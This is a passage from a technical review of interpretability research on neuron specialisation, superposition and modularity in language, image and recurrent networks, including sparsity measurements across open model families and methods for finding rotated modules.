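AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is easy, because the description "ships" would distinguish a passage about the *Titanic* from random text even if the neuron responded to no other ship. A harder test uses closely related examples, as with Gurnee and colleagues' politician neurons.

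Simulation is more demanding, because the model has to predict a neuron's activation at every token. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss the simulated activations reversed. For strong activations, they reversed 73 per cent of what perfect predictions could have reversed. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

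Weak activations are harder to describe, so it matters how much the model's performance depends on them. For each token, in each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2.00, that would raise the loss to about 2.06 and lower the typical probability it gives to the correct token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. This average increase is small given that more than nine-tenths of the activations were removed, but the loss could have risen more on a few difficult tokens.

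### What a neuron adds and what activates it

Shone and Dunlap's neuron for "John" shows why studies of a neuron's inputs can disagree with studies of its outputs. Someone who looks only at the passages that activate it may conclude that it is polysemantic, because one is about a password cracker and another is about a Gospel, but its output is the same name in both. An automated description of the neuron, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention the name.

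Looking at outputs also gives weak activations less importance. Suppose the same neuron has an activation of 5 for the password cracker, 4 for the Gospel and 0.2 for a recipe. A study of what activates the neuron might include all three texts. But the neuron adds only a twenty-fifth as much to the residual stream for the recipe as for the password cracker, so the recipe is weak evidence of what the neuron is for.

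The "John" neuron's gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds −w rather than w. Someone who looked only at w would conclude the opposite of what the neuron means.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find out what an output vector means. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the J-lens as estimating how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's present and future outputs, averaged over many contexts. It produces a list of the tokens that the change makes more likely. An older method, the logit lens, treats every layer as if it were the last. It works near the output but often fails in earlier layers, because the representations there are not yet in the form used to compute the output.

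Shone and Dunlap rarely found neurons that add two unrelated concepts at once (about 1 per cent or less). This is evidence that the kind of polysemanticity in Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example is uncommon in large models. The neuron in that example makes the tokens for both A and B more likely whenever it is on, even though only one of them can be correct.

Their result is less informative about neurons that have different functions at different times. A neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without adding both at once. A rate of 1 per cent is therefore compatible with Turner, Wu and Batson's description of neurons as contributing to several features depending on context.

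The J-lens can also miss a neuron's function when its effect depends on context. Suppose a neuron causes later layers to choose the second of two names in a sentence. This makes "Mary" more likely in one passage and "Peter" more likely in another. Averaged over many passages, the neuron might have no clear effect on any name, even though it has one precise function.

A model can spread a fact over many neurons even if every neuron is readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was distributed but still readable.

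### Does the meaning of an output change with depth?

Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They ran this test because earlier researchers had found that representations seem to change from layer to layer. If so, a vector that means "John" in layer 10 might mean nothing in layer 20, and comparing neurons at different depths would be difficult.

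The residual stream makes this plausible. A vector added in layer 10 stays in the running sum unless later layers cancel it, so a neuron in layer 25 can still use it. If the code changed at every layer, the network would have to translate everything already in the sum. The original InceptionV1 has no such sum, so the finding may not hold there.

With a stable code, neurons in different layers can support the same function by writing similar vectors. Methods that look for groups within one layer, like those of Zhang and colleagues and Pochinkov and colleagues, would find only that layer's part of such a group.

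The share of neurons with only one function may vary with depth even when outputs are stable. Cammarata lists depth among the factors that change this share. Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition in the first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers.

An early neuron may mainly supply later neurons with part of a pattern, such as the compound "social security". Its effect on the next token then depends on the activity of the other neurons in the pattern, and the J-lens averages over those combinations. A low rate of mixed outputs is therefore weaker evidence of clean neurons in the first layers than near the end of the model, where a neuron like the one for "John" affects the next token more directly.

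### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 2.9 per cent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether it holds more generally, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

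In all four families of dense models, this share fell as the models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in the case of Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many for each token. The last column below adjusts for the families' different size ranges, assuming steady growth between the smallest and largest models.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Approximate rise per tenfold increase in parameters |
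|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.7× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.8× |

Part of the rise comes from depth, since the smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The average number of neurons needed per layer rises only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600.

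These numbers don't show that individual neurons have more functions in larger models, because a larger model may do more with each token using neurons that are just as specialized. Sparsity as a percentage is a poor guide to how much work it would take to explain a prediction. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, someone who wanted to account for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to consider 286,000 activations.

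The test may also overestimate how many neurons a model needs, because it keeps the neurons with the strongest activations. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 3 adds more to the residual stream than one with an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 1. Ranking neurons by how much they add, or by their effect on the loss, might lower the estimate.

inneratom-ai raises two further problems with the results for mixtures of experts. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. If one counts its neurons as well, their model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same limit. That is still sparse, but less impressively so.

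The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixtures of experts, the neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, which suggests selectivity. But the test covered only tokens that the router had sent to each expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by k-means clustering instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

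The 90 per cent figure for clean poles needs a different test, in which people or models label neurons without knowing what answer to expect. inneratom-ai plans a study of this kind.

### Objections to Cammarata's essay

Cammarata's essay drew criticism soon after it appeared. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the objections that MIT Technology Review reported on 19 October. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

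The first part of Potts's objection is now somewhat weaker. Three weeks later, Tigges and colleagues published measurements that anyone can try to reproduce, though they measured only one model and share Cammarata's view. Shone and Dunlap's results came from a different organisation and used a different method.

Hilton's objection is harder to answer with this kind of evidence, because labelling neurons is only part of understanding a model. Suppose a computation depends on ten poles, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of having one main job. The chance that all ten do is only about 35 per cent. Even if they all do, one still has to work out how they interact, and most computations probably involve far more than ten poles.

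Cammarata accepts part of the criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata said that some people had taken the claims too far and that the findings were not a full solution. The evidence gives fairly good support to the narrower claim that neurons are a good place to start.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but returns to the original reasons for studying the inside of models. One was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. Descriptions based on ordinary text may be least reliable there. A neuron with a rare second mode, like the one for Colorado, could look entirely clean until an unusual prompt activated that mode.

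In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) run a more practical test, using neurons for safety work. They chose neurons by looking at the passages that activate them, their descriptions and their outputs, without training a new tool. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons therefore carry usable information, though a trained combination is often better for detection.

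### Readable neurons without separate modules

If most neurons in large language models have one main function, superposition inside neurons can't be the main reason modules are hard to find there. The residual stream may still contain overlapping features, as Linsefors expects. Another, simpler explanation is that neurons with one main function are easy to reuse.

The "John" neuron has a single function, but it supports facts about both computer security and the Bible, so switching it off could damage recall of both. A neuron that identifies the state a city is in could likewise help with questions about capitals, governors or time zones. The more general a neuron's function is, the more subjects it can help with, and the less likely it is to belong to a module for only one of them.

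Shone and Dunlap's work on fine-tuned models suggests the same. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training instead of building a separate part for the new behaviour. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If that knowledge were in its own module, it should be easier to delete, although a poor method could still fail.

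Han and colleagues found that tasks in the same domain share far more of their most important neurons than tasks in different domains. Neuron descriptions could help explain the overlap between domains. Reuse explains it if the shared neurons mostly have general functions, such as making a number or a name more likely, but polysemanticity is the better explanation if they have one function in arithmetic and an unrelated one in social reasoning.

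## Modules spread over many neurons

Two tasks can share many important neurons and still use separate computations, because each task may use a different combination of those neurons. A count of shared neurons, like the one by Han and colleagues, can't detect this separation. Saha and colleagues therefore also looked for modules among combinations of neurons, and found them in several networks whose individual neurons are not specialised.

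### From single neurons to combinations

Take a layer with D neurons and write its activations as a list, h. Saha and colleagues multiply h by a square matrix, Q, and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

Training adjusts Q so that the first block contains the information necessary for function A, the second contains the information necessary for function B, and the third contains everything else. Ablating A means setting the first block, z_A, to zero, undoing Q, and letting the network continue with the altered activations. A and B count as separate modules if ablating each in turn gives a double dissociation.

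They repeat the search with three sets of allowed matrices Q, each containing the one before it. At the unit level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons. At the orthogonal level, Q may be any rotation, so a block can consist of combinations of neurons, and different blocks are at right angles to each other. At the linear level, Q may be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch some directions far more than others, so the blocks don't have to be at right angles.

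A more detailed version of the earlier example, in which two neurons carried the sum and the difference of two signals, shows what a rotation can reveal. The network has to report the sign of a in task A and the sign of b in task B. Both are either +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The layer stores them at 45 degrees to its neurons:

h₁ = (a + b)/√2

h₂ = (a − b)/√2

Only the first neuron has a nonzero activation when a and b are equal, and only the second does when they differ. Without the first neuron, the network still answers both questions correctly when a and b differ, but its accuracy on both falls to chance when they are equal. The rotation recovers a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2, so setting one of these combinations to zero leaves the other intact.

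| What is missing | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The combination for a | 50% | 100% |
| The combination for b | 100% | 50% |

Saha and colleagues summarise such results in a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. Ablating the neurons gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and ablating the combinations gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, the highest possible value when guessing is right half the time.

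Both neurons are polysemantic, but the two functions are not in superposition, because the layer has two dimensions and the functions' directions are at right angles.

The linear level is less clear-cut, because a separation that appears only there may be a case of superposition rather than an alternative to it. Suppose a has the direction (1, 0) and b the direction (0.8, 0.6). These overlap, so no rotation can give each its own coordinate, but an invertible matrix can, because h₁ − (4/3)h₂ equals a and h₂/0.6 equals b. The matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, is 3. The closer the two directions are, the larger the condition number and the more the matrix amplifies noise. There are still only as many functions as dimensions, but Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition includes overlapping directions like these.

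### Recurrent networks that seemed to have no modules

The strongest evidence comes from recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into the same layer at every time step. In a 2019 experiment, neuroscientists trained such networks on 20 tasks like those they give to animals, such as remembering a direction or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. The number of clusters of neurons that formed depended mostly on the activation function. With ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, more than 80 per cent of the networks developed more than five clusters. In the network examined most closely, switching off a cluster impaired performance on a group of related tasks. With tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1, or with a version of tanh that sets negative values to zero, about 80 per cent had only two clusters, the fewest that the method allowed.

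Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, argued that the tanh networks also have clusters, but along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. They trained networks on 15 tasks and divided each task into stages, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding. Stages that required the same kind of computation used similar patterns of activity, whichever activation function the network had, but in the tanh networks these patterns didn't correspond to separate sets of neurons. This is indirect evidence of modules, because similar activity doesn't show that the network can lose one computation and keep another. The ablations they illustrate come from a softplus network.

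Saha and colleagues ran the missing ablations. They trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 of the tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation. One requires responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They counted a neuron as specialised if the variance of its activity was at least three times as high in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74 per cent of neurons were specialised in the softplus networks and 30 per cent in the tanh networks.

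| Level | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit (neurons ranked by specialisation) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a more thorough search for the best sets of neurons raised the unit-level index only to 0.08. Sets of neurons therefore hardly separate the two tasks, although combinations of neurons do.

The indices are better than they look, because the practical maximum is well below 1. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responds in random directions is still right 20 per cent of the time. The index therefore can't go much above 0.8, unless the damage makes the network systematically wrong. The softplus networks come close to that limit, and the tanh networks reach more than half of it. The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 is probably due to the search missing the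 best matrix, rather than to the network. Every rotation is also an invertible matrix, so the best matrix at the linear level can't be worse than the best rotation.

The pattern was different in a task where the network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context signal determines which one it has to report. In ten tanh networks, neither sets of neurons nor rotations separated the two decisions, whether the blocks had two dimensions or 50. At the linear level, the index was about 0.28 with 15 dimensions per block. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 per cent, but accuracy on colour only to 84 per cent. Removing the colour block lowered accuracy on colour to 56 per cent and on motion to 85 per cent. Since guessing gives 50 per cent, the index could not have been much higher than 0.37.

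However, these networks are only partly divided into a motion part and a colour part. Removing everything outside the two blocks lowered accuracy to about 72 per cent on both decisions, so some of what the network needs is common to both decisions.

### Why some networks use separate neurons

Driscoll and colleagues attribute the difference between the activation functions to the penalty on activity. Computations that could interfere with each other need directions at right angles. If activations can't be negative and training penalises large ones, the penalty is smallest when each of these directions is a single neuron.

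*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) works out when representing variables in separate neurons takes less energy than mixing them in one. Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1, and energy is measured as the average squared activation. A neuron that represents one variable needs a bias of 1 to keep its activation from going negative, so two separate neurons add 1² + 1² = 2 to the energy. A single neuron that represents the sum needs a bias of 2 if both variables can be −1 at once, which adds 4, so separate neurons use less energy. But if the sum never falls below −1.2 in the data, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, which adds 1.44, so mixing uses less. The other terms in the comparison are equal in this simple case.

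Modularity therefore depends mostly on whether the extreme combinations occur. Dorrell and colleagues tested this with a network that received images containing a single bright pixel. It had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. The hidden layer used separate neurons for the two answers only when activations could not be negative and training penalised energy. Leaving out combinations at the corners, such as the lowest region number with the lowest position number, made neurons mix the two answers, but leaving out those along the diagonal did not. The theory assumes that there are more neurons than variables, so neurons can become unspecialised even when there is no shortage of them.

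With tanh, a neuron needs no bias to represent negative values, so separate neurons lose this advantage. But the theory doesn't easily explain the rectified tanh networks of 2019, most of which still had only two clusters even though their activations were never negative. The fact that tanh levels off for large inputs may also matter. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports evidence against this. In two of its tasks, networks with a sigmoid, which levels off but is never negative, followed paths of activity like those of ReLU networks and unlike those of tanh networks. However, similar paths of activity across the whole network don't guarantee similar clusters.

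InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so rotated modules are a less likely explanation for its polysemantic neurons than for those of a tanh network. With ReLU, the theory predicts that features that occur independently will have separate neurons if there are enough neurons and training penalises activity or something similar.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also applied their method to ordinary image and language models. For the image models, they took 800 photographs and redrew each in 800 painting styles. They then trained Q so that pictures with the same content had similar values in one block and pictures with the same style had similar values in the other.

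The test used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles. Each picture had exactly 99 others with the same style and 99 with the same content. For each picture, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style. The style ratio is this count in the style block divided by the count in the content block, so 1 means that the blocks are equally good at finding the style. The content ratio works the same way. The results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, are:

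| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The separation is uneven even at the linear level, because the style block keeps a lot of information about content. When only the nearest neighbour counts, the style block retrieves the right content 69 per cent as often as the content block does, whereas the content block retrieves the right style 14 per cent as often as the style block does.

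For language models, they tried to separate grammar from meaning. They used 627 sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words. The grammar score is 1 minus the meaning block's success rate at finding grammatical matches divided by the grammar block's. The meaning score is the reverse. A score of 0 means no advantage for the right block. The text attributes the main results to GPT-2 XL, while the table's caption names Pythia 410M. A fuller table in the appendix lists both models and shows that the caption is right. For the single nearest match, the scores are:

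| Level | Pythia, grammar | Pythia, meaning | GPT-2 XL, grammar | GPT-2 XL, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The low unit-level scores are compatible with the evidence that most MLP neurons in large language models have one main function. Saha and colleagues used the output of the second-to-last layer, averaged over all the words in a sentence. In these models, that output is presumably the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own to align grammar or meaning with individual coordinates.

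In GPT-2 XL, both scores stayed high in every layer, so this kind of modularity doesn't fade with depth, at least in the one model where this was checked. The image models were tested only at the second-to-last layer, so those tests can't show whether content and style are easier to separate in early or late layers.

The profile in GPT-2 XL may be flat because blocks respond to shared function words, which are available from the first layer onwards. Two of the sentences with matching grammar, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting", share "through", "their" and "when". A block that mainly responds to such words would group many grammatically matched sentences without representing grammar. Saha and colleagues report little overlap between such sentences, but they counted only identical tokens at the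 same position. Averaging over a sentence largely discards position, so a shared word can still help when it occurs one place later. Sentences with the same structure but different function words would be a better test. Paraphrases have a similar problem because they often share words with the original, as the paper acknowledges.

### Could the method create the modules it finds?

A matrix for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might be flexible enough to separate almost anything. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test this.

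In the motion and colour networks, the trained matrices had an average index of 0.26 in this comparison, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. With shuffled content and style labels, the ratios for Swin-Base stayed close to 1.

The method also found little or no separation where none should exist. Choosing the stronger of two stimuli involves much the same computation whether they appear together or with a delay in between. For these two tasks, the highest index at the linear level was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks, even with the most favourable settings. The method separated the content of stylised handwritten digits from their style, but could not separate their content from the category of digit, because the exact content determines the category.

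The separation doesn't depend on extreme stretching either. Some of the matrices for Swin-Base had condition numbers of around 10,000. In two dimensions, a matrix like that could separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart, which would be useless to a network with any noise. But the separation also succeeded with much smaller condition numbers.

Together, the controls make it unlikely that the method produces modules from nothing. They don't cover the case where two properties are real and independent but the network doesn't use them in its computation. For example, the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture might both be readable from a layer's activations. If a matrix separated them as well as it separates content and style, the result would show only that both are readable, and calling them modules would be misleading.

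For the recurrent networks, ablation answers this objection, because removing a block makes the network fail. The vision and language tests examine which pictures or sentences are neighbours within a block, but don't run the model with the block removed. The motion and colour networks show why ablation matters. In each, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, explaining 77 per cent of its variance on average, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest testing whether a model without its content block can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

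ResNets are an exception. In the five tested, neither ratio rose above 1.3 at the linear level, while most of the other image models had style ratios of 10 or more. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a way that is harder to separate linearly. But in ResNet-101, the style ratio was 1.4 at the unit level and only 1.1 at the linear level, even though the linear level includes every reordering of the neurons. Either the search found a poor solution or the solution didn't carry over to new pictures. The low ratios are therefore weak evidence that ResNets lack these modules.

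### Telling the explanations apart

Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several variables. One long-standing explanation for such neurons is that they make a network more flexible. For example, suppose a shopper wants a ripe banana to eat now or an unripe one for later in the week. Let r be 1 for a ripe banana and −1 for an unripe one, and let c be 1 for now and −1 for later. The shopper should take the banana if r and c are equal, but no weighted sum of r and c can separate those cases from the others. Two mixed neurons can. ReLU(r + c − 1) is active only for a ripe banana now, and ReLU(−r − c − 1) only for an unripe banana for later, so the shopper should take the banana if either neuron is active.

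Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied networks that learn rules of this kind and distinguished three solutions. The network can use a separate group of neurons for each context, as in the banana example, use a separate subspace for each context, which is the same arrangement rotated, or mix the variables without any such structure. Separate groups of neurons emerged mainly when the input was low-dimensional, with each variable on its own direction. When the input already mixed the variables nonlinearly, the network developed either subspaces or an unstructured mixture, depending on how many tasks it had to learn. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, report that modular representations help a network learn related tasks quickly, while non-modular ones help with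 unrelated tasks.

This suggests another reason why neurons might become less specialised with depth. If each layer passes a more mixed input to the next, deeper layers would be less likely to use separate neurons, even with enough neurons for every feature. Johnston and Fusi varied the input to a network with one hidden layer, so this is a guess about deep networks.

Whereas superposition saves dimensions, an unstructured mixture can spread a few variables over many of them, because it may need a different direction for every combination of values. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 1,024 combinations. The explanations also differ in what should make the neurons more specialised:

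| Why neurons are unspecialised | Can an invertible matrix separate the functions? | What should make neurons more specialised |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated modules | Yes | Activations that can't be negative, with a penalty on activity |
| Superposition | Perhaps groups of features, but not every feature | More neurons |
| Nonlinear mixing | Sometimes, as with separate subspaces for each context | Inputs that keep the variables apart |
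| Shared computation | No | Tasks with less in common |

A successful separation doesn't rule out superposition. A layer could store 100 colour features in ten dimensions and 100 shape features in another ten, with the two sets of dimensions at right angles. A rotation would then separate colour from shape perfectly, although the features within each set would still overlap. One could detect this overlap by presenting inputs with more and more colour features at once. Errors in reading each feature should grow with the number present if the features are in superposition, but not if they are merely rotated.

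Rotation could also explain the low localisation shares in mixed5b, the last block of InceptionV1, because a feature whose direction isn't aligned with any one neuron can spread over several branches. If retraining the block with more neurons didn't raise the shares, the next thing to try would be a stronger penalty on activity, because the penalty is lower when features that vary independently have separate neurons.

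## Small networks trained under controlled constraints

Retraining a large image network with one component changed takes a lot of compute. With small networks, researchers can choose the tasks, change one constraint at a time and train dozens of copies.

### Two modules and the connections between them

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) joins two recurrent subnetworks of 100 neurons each. Each subnetwork receives its own handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each subnetwork needs only one bit of information about the other's digit, whether it is odd or even, so the task should make specialisation easy.

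They varied p, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction that exist. For this design, the measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 when almost none do.

They measured specialisation in three ways. First, they put a bottleneck of five neurons between each subnetwork and its output, froze the trained network, and retrained only the final connections to recognise one of the digits. The test needs the bottleneck because a readout from all 100 neurons works very well even if the recurrent weights are random. Second, they searched for the 5 per cent of weights that best recognise one digit and counted how many were in each subnetwork. Third, they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a subnetwork's activations remained.

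For each measure, a subnetwork's specialisation is the result for its own digit minus the result for the other digit, divided by the sum of the two. If retraining gives 90 per cent accuracy on the subnetwork's own digit and 30 per cent on the other, its specialisation is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5.

By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which leaves fewer than about 100 connections in each direction. By the second, it did not rise much until Q reached about 0.4, which leaves about 1,100 connections. At a Q of 0.35, with 82 per cent of possible connections missing, there was little or no specialisation. Béna and Goodman suggest the threshold may be so extreme because the subnetworks need to exchange only one bit. A task requiring more communication might have a different threshold.

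In their 2025 version, Béna and Goodman used modules of 25 neurons and changed two of the measures. For one, they trained a separate network to read a digit from a single module. For the other, they trained a readout on both modules and then removed one. They also corrected each result for guessing and stopped dividing the difference by the sum. Together, these changes raise the score in the example from 0.5 to 0.67. All three measures still rose sharply only near the maximum Q. Accuracy on the whole task increased with the number of connections, so the most specialised networks were the least accurate.

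When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of connections. When both modules received both digits, they specialised less, and module size mattered most. They divided the work when a module had too few neurons to recognise both digits, whereas in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a shortage of neurons makes features share them. Specialisation and sharing can occur in the same network, since a module that handles only one digit may still have neurons that respond to several unrelated strokes.

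These networks have a single recurrent layer, but running it for several steps is like passing a signal through several layers with the same weights. Béna and Goodman controlled the step at which the modules communicated. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation dropped at that step and then stayed level. With noisy inputs, where every step brings new information, specialisation kept falling. The first result fits the idea that AlexNet's specialisation fades because its two halves mix at the third layer, rather than because of depth itself.

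### Branches with two tasks to divide

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021), an anonymous workshop paper, studies a network whose two branches stay separate until a final linear layer combines their outputs. The network predicts the stripe angle and average colour of small images of striped patches. One branch is convolutional, which suits detecting edges, and the other is fully connected, which suits averaging.

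In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch handled the angle task and the fully connected branch handled the colour task. Removing the fully connected branch left the average error on angle at 0.007, while removing the convolutional branch raised it to 0.337, as high as removing both. Colour showed the reverse pattern, so this is a double dissociation. Making one task far more important than the other didn't change which branch handled which task. A branch's design can therefore determine what it specialises in, which makes specialisation in InceptionV1 harder to interpret because its branches have different filter widths.

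The researchers then trained a network with two identical convolutional branches to report the angle and size of the stripes. Over five runs, the average error on angle was 0.008 with both branches, 0.050 with the better one alone and 0.272 with the worse one alone. The 0.050 average has a standard deviation of 0.083, so it probably reflects one or two runs in which both branches contributed. So identical branches also specialise, but less reliably. The researchers suspect a feedback loop between the branches, similar to the one Voss and colleagues proposed between the layers of a branch.

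Specialisation also depended on the training schedule. When training switched between the angle and size tasks after every pass through the data, the branches specialised almost completely. When it switched every ten passes, both branches contributed to both tasks. Brokman and Gilboa's account of branches competing to remove a shared error could explain this. If both tasks are present, a branch that solves one leaves only the other task's error for the other branch to learn from. During a long block on angle, angle is the only source of error, so both branches learn it.

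The network performed much worse when its branches shared the work. The intact network's error on angle was 0.084 with the longer blocks, about 13 times the 0.0065 with rapid switching. But networks tend to forget one task while training on another, even with the protection against forgetting used here, so the longer blocks may simply have prevented either branch from learning its task well enough to specialise.

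### Five rules in one network

Removing a whole branch can't show at what depth it became specialised. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, measured specialisation at each depth in a network without branches. The network has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons and receives two numbers, a and b, as seven binary digits each. It computes five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule has its own group of seven outputs, which give the last seven binary digits of the result. For a = 12 and b = 10, the correct answers are 22, 120, 16, 100 and 8, where 16 and 8 are the last seven binary digits of 144 and 264.

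The training loss includes a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the average absolute weights in each layer's weight matrix. It pushes small weights towards zero as hard as large ones, so many reach zero, whereas a penalty on squared weights tends to leave many small, nonzero weights.

To find out what each weight does, Shi and colleagues set each of the 194,700 weights to zero, one at a time. They measured the average squared change in each rule's outputs, relative to the usual size of those outputs. For each rule, they selected the quarter of weights in each table with the largest effects, leaving out any whose effect was practically zero.

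Their modularity score, M, shows how far the effects of these weights are concentrated on single rules. Let p₁ to p₅ be the five rules' shares of one weight's total effect, counting only rules for which the weight was selected. The weight's concentration is

z = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight that affects only one rule has a z of 1. A weight that affects two rules equally has a z of (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375, and one that affects all five equally has a z of 0. M is the average of z over a block of weights, with each weight counted in proportion to its total effect. If one weight has 90 per cent of a block's total effect and a z of 1, and another has the remaining 10 per cent and a z of 0, M is 0.9.

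The three blocks contain the weights into the first, second and third hidden layers, respectively. Shi and colleagues tracked M during training in 30 networks for each penalty strength, estimating the effects from gradients to save time. Without a penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three blocks, so the deepest block was no more specialised than the first. With a penalty strength of 1, M reached 0.440 in the second block and 0.481 in the third.

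With a strength of 5, the third block's M rose from 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.883 after 5,000. A weight with 95 per cent of its effect on one rule and 5 per cent on another would have an M close to 0.883. The second block's M levelled off at an intermediate value, and the first block stayed only weakly specialised. Doubling the strength to 10 barely changed the third block's M, which was 0.874. Penalties on squared weights produced much less specialisation in the deeper blocks.

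Shi and colleagues also deleted all the weights except those selected for one rule. With the sparsity penalty, the remaining network did nearly as well on that rule as the full network and worse on the other rules. The difference was moderate. In a later experiment that gave one rule extra importance during training, the relative accuracy on the rule whose weights they kept exceeded the average for the other four by 0.16 to 0.19 in the two most selective conditions. These figures understate the separation somewhat, because they scored each binary digit separately and guessing gets about half of them right.

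The selected weights can also work in new combinations. For a(a + b), Shi and colleagues ran the input through the addition weights, rounded the result to binary digits, and fed it with a into the multiplication weights. Without retraining, this combination recovered much of the full network's accuracy on that rule, and matched or exceeded it at penalty strengths of 5 and 10. Recombination also worked without the penalty, though with many more weights, so it shows that reusable parts can be extracted but not that they were separate in the original network.

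### Specialised weights near separate outputs

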